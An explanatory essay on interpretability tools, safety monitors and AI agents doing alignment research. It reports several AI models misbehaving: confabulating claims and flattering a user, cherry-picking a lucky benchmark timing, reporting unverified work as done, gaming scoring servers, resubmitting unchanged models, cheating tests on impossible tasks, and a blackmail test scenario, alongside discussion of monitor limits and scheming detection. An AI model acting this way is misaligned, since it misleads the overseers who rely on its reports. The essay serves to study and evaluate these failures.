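
An oracle's stated confidence was no use for judging whether its answer was right. Gemma-2-9B gave its confidence as "100" nearly every time, and Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when wrong. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are similarly unreliable, since they often omit the real cause of an answer. Sampling 20 answers and measuring their agreement worked much better, although, like semantic entropy, this method can't detect an error that the oracle repeats every time.

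Scoring each of the 20 candidate words worked best, partly because it stopped oracles from giving useless answers such as "secret" or "password". But an auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such list, and with a list that omits the true answer, this method can only produce a wrong one.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried to reduce false statements by changing how descriptions are produced. Their system first writes out the text that an activation seems to come from, without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions from that text. On 250 one-sentence patient summaries, three question-answering methods invented a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for the new system. The new system gave the right name in 3% of cases, compared with 1% to 9% for the others, so it mostly left names out.

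The improvement had drawbacks. After Zhao and colleagues trained the system to prefer reconstructions that preserved the meaning, it identified the patient's sex correctly only 70% of the time, no better than a model with no information. In their main tests, the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 0.6% to 28%. The rate of invented names was already low (6%) before this training, probably because the system writes the text before it is asked for a name. The system is also designed to recover the input, so by Li and colleagues' standard it reads the text more faithfully but doesn't explain what the target model did with it.

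### Checks a researcher could run

The easiest check is to give a second model only the text and ask it for the same kind of description. Suppose the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) correctly predict, for 80 of 100 prompts, whether the reply will be in the wrong language. If the model that reads only the prompts is right about 78, the NLA has added almost nothing. The test texts should contain information that the target model detects but does not mention. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine different native languages, because a model may use a writer's native language to predict the next word but is probably not trained to comment on it.

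A researcher can also swap activations, much as Zhang and Li swapped the values of two genes. Swapping activations from unrelated texts is too easy a test, because NLA descriptions already match their own activations perfectly. A harder test uses two prompts that differ only in whether even numbers are rewarded or penalized. The swap should reverse which description mentions a reward and which mentions a penalty, and the descriptions should otherwise agree. For an oracle, one of the swapped activations should come from a model with no secret word, to see whether the oracle names one anyway.

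Training several NLAs, each starting from different guessed descriptions, would show which claims depend on those guesses. Agreement among the NLAs is more convincing if the guesses come from different models, since NLAs that all learned from Claude's guesses may share Claude's mistakes. This check takes the most compute. Training an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the first stage.

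No text can confirm a claim about reasoning, so the best option is to predict the effect of an intervention and record the prediction before running it. For example, a researcher might predict that changing "reward" to "penalty" at one particular token, with a fixed strength, will raise the share of odd answers above 50%, and that editing an invented detail will leave it below 10%. Fixing the token and strength in advance prevents the researcher from searching for a combination that works. A failed prediction would count against the description, though the reconstructor could also have caused the failure.

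### Use in monitoring

Anthropic already relies on tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the company's interpretability team now focuses more on work likely to help safety within about 18 months and less on explaining networks completely. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems without it much better than earlier Claude models did.

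Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are also slow. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so a monitor can examine only part of a long transcript. In the test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, sampling 50 tokens from each response found fewer signs of suspicion than the model had openly written. Investigators can check an alarming description against the model's actions, but a harmless one may only mean that the monitor sampled the wrong tokens.

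## AI agents doing alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. AI companies now give part of this work to AI agents, so an agent's bad explanation could affect whether the next model is judged safe to release. Much of the work is ordinary engineering, and Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two well-documented errors that occurred there.

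### A placeholder message and a lucky measurement

A user was simplifying software that runs agents. Whenever a background task finished, the software added the result to the conversation as a user message, followed by a placeholder reply, "Acknowledged." The user asked whether the placeholder was necessary. Mythos Preview answered that it wasn't, because Anthropic's interface accepts two user messages in a row. It suggested that the placeholder was there to help the system reuse stored text from earlier requests.

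The model then reversed itself and claimed that the interface rejects consecutive user messages. In its reasoning, it supported the claim with a line of documentation recalled from memory. When the user asked for a test, the model sent two user messages in a row, and the interface returned a normal reply.

The model confabulated the claim about rejected messages, and a single call refuted it. The quoted documentation was out of date. The call did not test the idea about stored text, which the model had already dropped as "a reach". To find out why the placeholder existed, the user could have looked up the change that introduced it, or removed it and measured whether the system reused less text. All three of the model's answers agreed with the user, even though two of them contradicted each other.

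The other error occurred after a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code under names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but still recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds, about two standard deviations faster, as "NEW BEST".

If the timings follow a bell curve, a run will be at least that fast about 2.3% of the time, so 100 runs of unchanged code would have a 90% chance of including at least one. The "record" is the best of many tries, like the top score when an agent tests ten equally good methods. Programmers sometimes report the fastest run because other activity on a computer mostly slows a program down, but for a fair comparison the old and new versions then need the same number of runs. A simple check would be to run each version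 20 times, alternating between them, and compare the medians. Reading the model's notes would also have revealed the problem immediately, because the model called the result a "lucky measurement" there.

### Counting errors in everyday use

Two incidents don't show how common such errors are. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 gives counts from 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model.

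| Problem | Uses out of 886 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 (4.6%) | Reported a software release as healthy after checking for one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type built up |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 (1.8%) | Called a rebuilt revenue report "verified end-to-end" without running it; it failed as soon as the user ran it |
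| Invented key details | 3 (0.3%) | Reported a clash between identically named credentials, based on a test session in which nothing had happened |

In the last example, Claude wrote that it was "indeterminate" which credential the software would use. This sounds as if a test had given different results each time. When the user asked for proof, Claude checked the session and found no activity in it.

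Anthropic found these cases by having Claude read the transcripts with two prompts, one to find clear problems that seemed fixable and the other to find mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then clustered the problems and picked examples that were severe, representative and easy to understand.

The percentages are shares of uses, so they don't measure how likely any one claim is to be wrong. A single use can run to hundreds of messages. If each of the 886 uses contained 50 factual claims, 41 bad guesses would be about 0.1% of all the claims.

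But the count probably misses many errors. The prompts exclude minor mistakes, and Claude could only flag a problem that left some sign in the transcript. In all three examples in the table, the error was discovered because something broke or the user asked a pointed question. If nobody had challenged these claims, they might have looked like verified facts. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many errors Claude missed.

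There are no comparable counts for later models. In September 2026, Anthropic described the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 as more modest than those of some earlier models, but the model still often stated easy-to-check guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. In November, the product page *Claude Fable 5.2* said that the newest model checks its own results on long runs by "building controls and flagging results that don't reproduce". Those habits would have prevented both of the April errors, but the page is marketing and gives no figures. The November system card's remarks about overestimated novelty, which Mowshowitz quotes, are less favorable.

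### Nine agents and one score

Errors like these matter less if an outside score decides whether the work succeeded. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents an alignment problem with such a score. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, without always knowing which answers are right. To simulate this, a small language model (the teacher) labels training data for a larger one (the student). In the main task, the labels record which of two chatbot replies the teacher judges better. The challenge is to train the student on these partly wrong labels so that it uses what it already knows rather than just copying the teacher's mistakes.

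The score is called the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best score of 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

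The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods, while the two researchers only tuned methods from earlier papers. The agents could also submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and see the score each time. Wen and colleagues accept that this essentially turned their test data into validation data, so the 0.97 is not a true held-out result.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data, and others exploited feedback from the server. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. On mathematics and coding, some methods that relied on accidental patterns also passed a test on different questions, because those questions contained the same patterns. New data can expose an overfitted method only if they don't share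 the flaw it exploits.

For a harder test, the researchers applied two ideas that the agents had developed on the chat data to mathematics and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the method. The idea with the highest score worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers attribute this failure to the method's reliance on the student's initial guesses, which are much weaker on code. This explanation is post hoc but testable, because it implies that the method will fail on any other dataset where the student's initial guesses are poor.

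The researchers also tried one of the agents' better ideas, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they measured the model's preferences badly, because they had it choose between A and B in a single token without reasoning first. They could be right, but Lakatos would have counted this kind of repair as progress only if it led to a new success. Someone would have to let the model reason first and see whether the gain appears.

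### Whether a method works for the stated reason

A high PGR is evidence that a method works on this problem, but the agent's account of why it works needs a separate test. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.62, measures how much the student's error on each training example falls during training. According to its rationale, a large fall means the example contains real structure, and almost no fall means it is mostly noise, so the method treats the labels of the 40% of examples whose error falls least as less certain.

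To test this rationale with a null control, a researcher could shuffle the measurements among the examples, so that the method softens a random 40% of labels, and retrain the student. If the PGR stayed at 0.62, the measurements would contribute nothing, and softening labels might help for a different reason.

Wen and colleagues report that their agents usually ran extensive experiments with parts of a method removed. Such experiments can identify parts that don't help, but they don't show that the remaining parts help for the reason their inventor gave. The project also provides some evidence that a good rationale is a poor guide to results. The researchers had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and many that sounded principled did not work.

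### Ten alignment failures with preset benchmarks

Two of the same researchers took more precautions in an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The team had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. For each behaviour, the team chose three to five benchmarks in advance and kept another hidden. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions.

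The new model's score on each benchmark is the share it closes of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent can't score well by fitting some benchmarks and ignoring the rest. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is 0. When the researchers had agents optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

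Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the motivation for it. The system froze this paper before any results came in, so the agent couldn't change its rationale to fit them (HARKing). Freezing the papers doesn't prevent selection among them, however. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each kind of behaviour, and the rationale for the top-scoring method will look like a successful prediction even if all of the rationales were wrong.

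The methods themselves worked well. For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If useless methods had an even chance of doing so, all ten would succeed only about once in 1,000 tries. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models did better in nearly every comparison when Chen and colleagues tested them with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

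The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers proposed ideas. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, much as Mythos Preview had rerun identical code. Only one of the excluded methods had reached the top three in its group. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring system caught, and Claude Opus 4.8, the model that the agents ran on, also reviewed the suspicious cases. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection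 and that other agents might.

Some of the study's secondary findings have much weaker support. Removing the forum where agents shared results lowered the score for reducing sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once. The two scores before removal differ by about six points, and if that difference is due to chance, chance could also explain the whole drop after removing the forum. Chen and colleagues call these results suggestive.

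Finally, they had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Its best solution reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the earlier result with Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 had tested more than 50 solutions on Petri, and the 65% is also a Petri score, so in this experiment Petri was an optimization target and no longer an independent test.

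### How sound papers could add up to a wrong conclusion

Both studies measured success with scores that people had designed. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) focus on questions that have no such score. They argue that a developer could end up with a misleading safety assessment even if none of its agents tried to deceive anyone.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. The developer can't safely release the model into dangerous situations to find out, so it has to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and measurements of the model's internal activity. Someone must then judge how much each proxy reveals about the model's real-world behaviour and combine the evidence into one estimate.

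People often misjudge whether an explanation is untestable or overfitted. Training agents to earn human approval doesn't correct these errors, and it favours mistakes that human reviewers fail to notice. Agents with the same weights and training data will also tend to make the same mistakes. In physics, later experiments usually correct a wrong idea, but researchers might not correct a wrong idea about a dangerous model until after the model is released.

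The conclusion can be wrong even if every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper had an 80% chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming, and that the developer starts at even odds. If the results were independent, ten favourable ones would multiply the odds that the model is safe by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and leave about a 0.1% chance that it is scheming.

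Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that in this case a scheming model would do as well on the tests as a safe one. The probability of ten favourable results is then

- 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 if the model is safe
- 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0108 if it is scheming

The evidence favours safety by only about 10 to 1, which leaves a 9% chance of scheming. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would not reduce that chance further. But if five of the ten papers relied on an unrelated theory, also with a 10% chance of being false, the risk would fall to about 1.6%.

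### Comparing the argument with the results

The two studies provide some evidence that agents are not independent. In the weak-to-strong study, agents that could choose their own direction quickly settled on a few ideas, such as having the student train on its own answers. Giving each agent a different direction kept the ideas varied and led to better scores. In the later study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one basic approach, and 95% of the methods for power-seeking used another. This convergence suggests that ten agents running on one model shouldn't count as ten separate opinions. However, it did no obvious harm, since the scores kept rising, and agents that use the same method don't necessarily make the same error.

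The studies provide little evidence about the central claim, that agents will make serious errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing benchmarks, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about research that depends on human judgement. People still had to decide whether the benchmarks represented how models behave in use, and neither study included that decision in the agents' tasks.

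METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic published the findings in the September system card. METR found that the model was especially strong on tasks with a clear numerical score and plenty of feedback. It did worse than experts on an open-ended research task and a set of conceptual arguments, the two tests that required the most judgement. Bowkis and colleagues would expect this pattern. However, METR could tell that the work was below expert level, so these were not undetected errors.

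An argument about undetected errors risks being unfalsifiable, because a clean record could mean either that there were no errors or that nobody found them. Bowkis and colleagues avoid this by proposing tests for which somebody knows the right answer. For example, researchers could give agents problems that only specialists can grade, or problems solved after the agent's training data ended. They could also hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many the reviewers catch.

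If the argument is right, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors in agents' research than in comparable research by people. Finding that they catch an equal or larger share would weaken the argument considerably.

Impossible tasks are already a simple version of such a test, because any report of success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Tests can expose a false report on a coding task, but no program can check an agent's answer when someone asks whether ten honesty experiments prove that a model is safe.

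### People also read too much into AI behaviour

Human researchers are an imperfect standard too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In one famous story, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Admirers concluded that she had invented a name for the swan, but she could have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace's team later studied video of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs followed prompts from his teachers.

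Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They argue that researchers attribute human traits to models too readily, rely too much on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of scheming. Without a control condition, readers of a transcript that seems to reveal a hidden plan can't tell whether the model would have done the same thing if it had nothing to gain.

Part of this criticism has good answers. One well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, which is often what safety researchers want to know. Claims about how common the behaviour is or what caused it do need controls. Some research on models has good ones, such as Turpin and colleagues' experiments with biased prompts. Researchers can also repeat such experiments hundreds of times with the same model, which nobody could do with Washoe.

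People can also give a model too much credit for research. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic heard several claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution. It followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up mainly positive claims, so it was less likely to find contributions that people had underrated.

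The counts of Mythos 5's errors also lack a human control. Anthropic presents them as evidence of how the model falls short of human researchers, but engineers also state guesses as facts and call work finished before they have tested it. Anthropic could apply the same two prompts to 886 samples of its engineers' work, with the authors' identities hidden, and compare the results with the model's counts of 41, 16 and 3.
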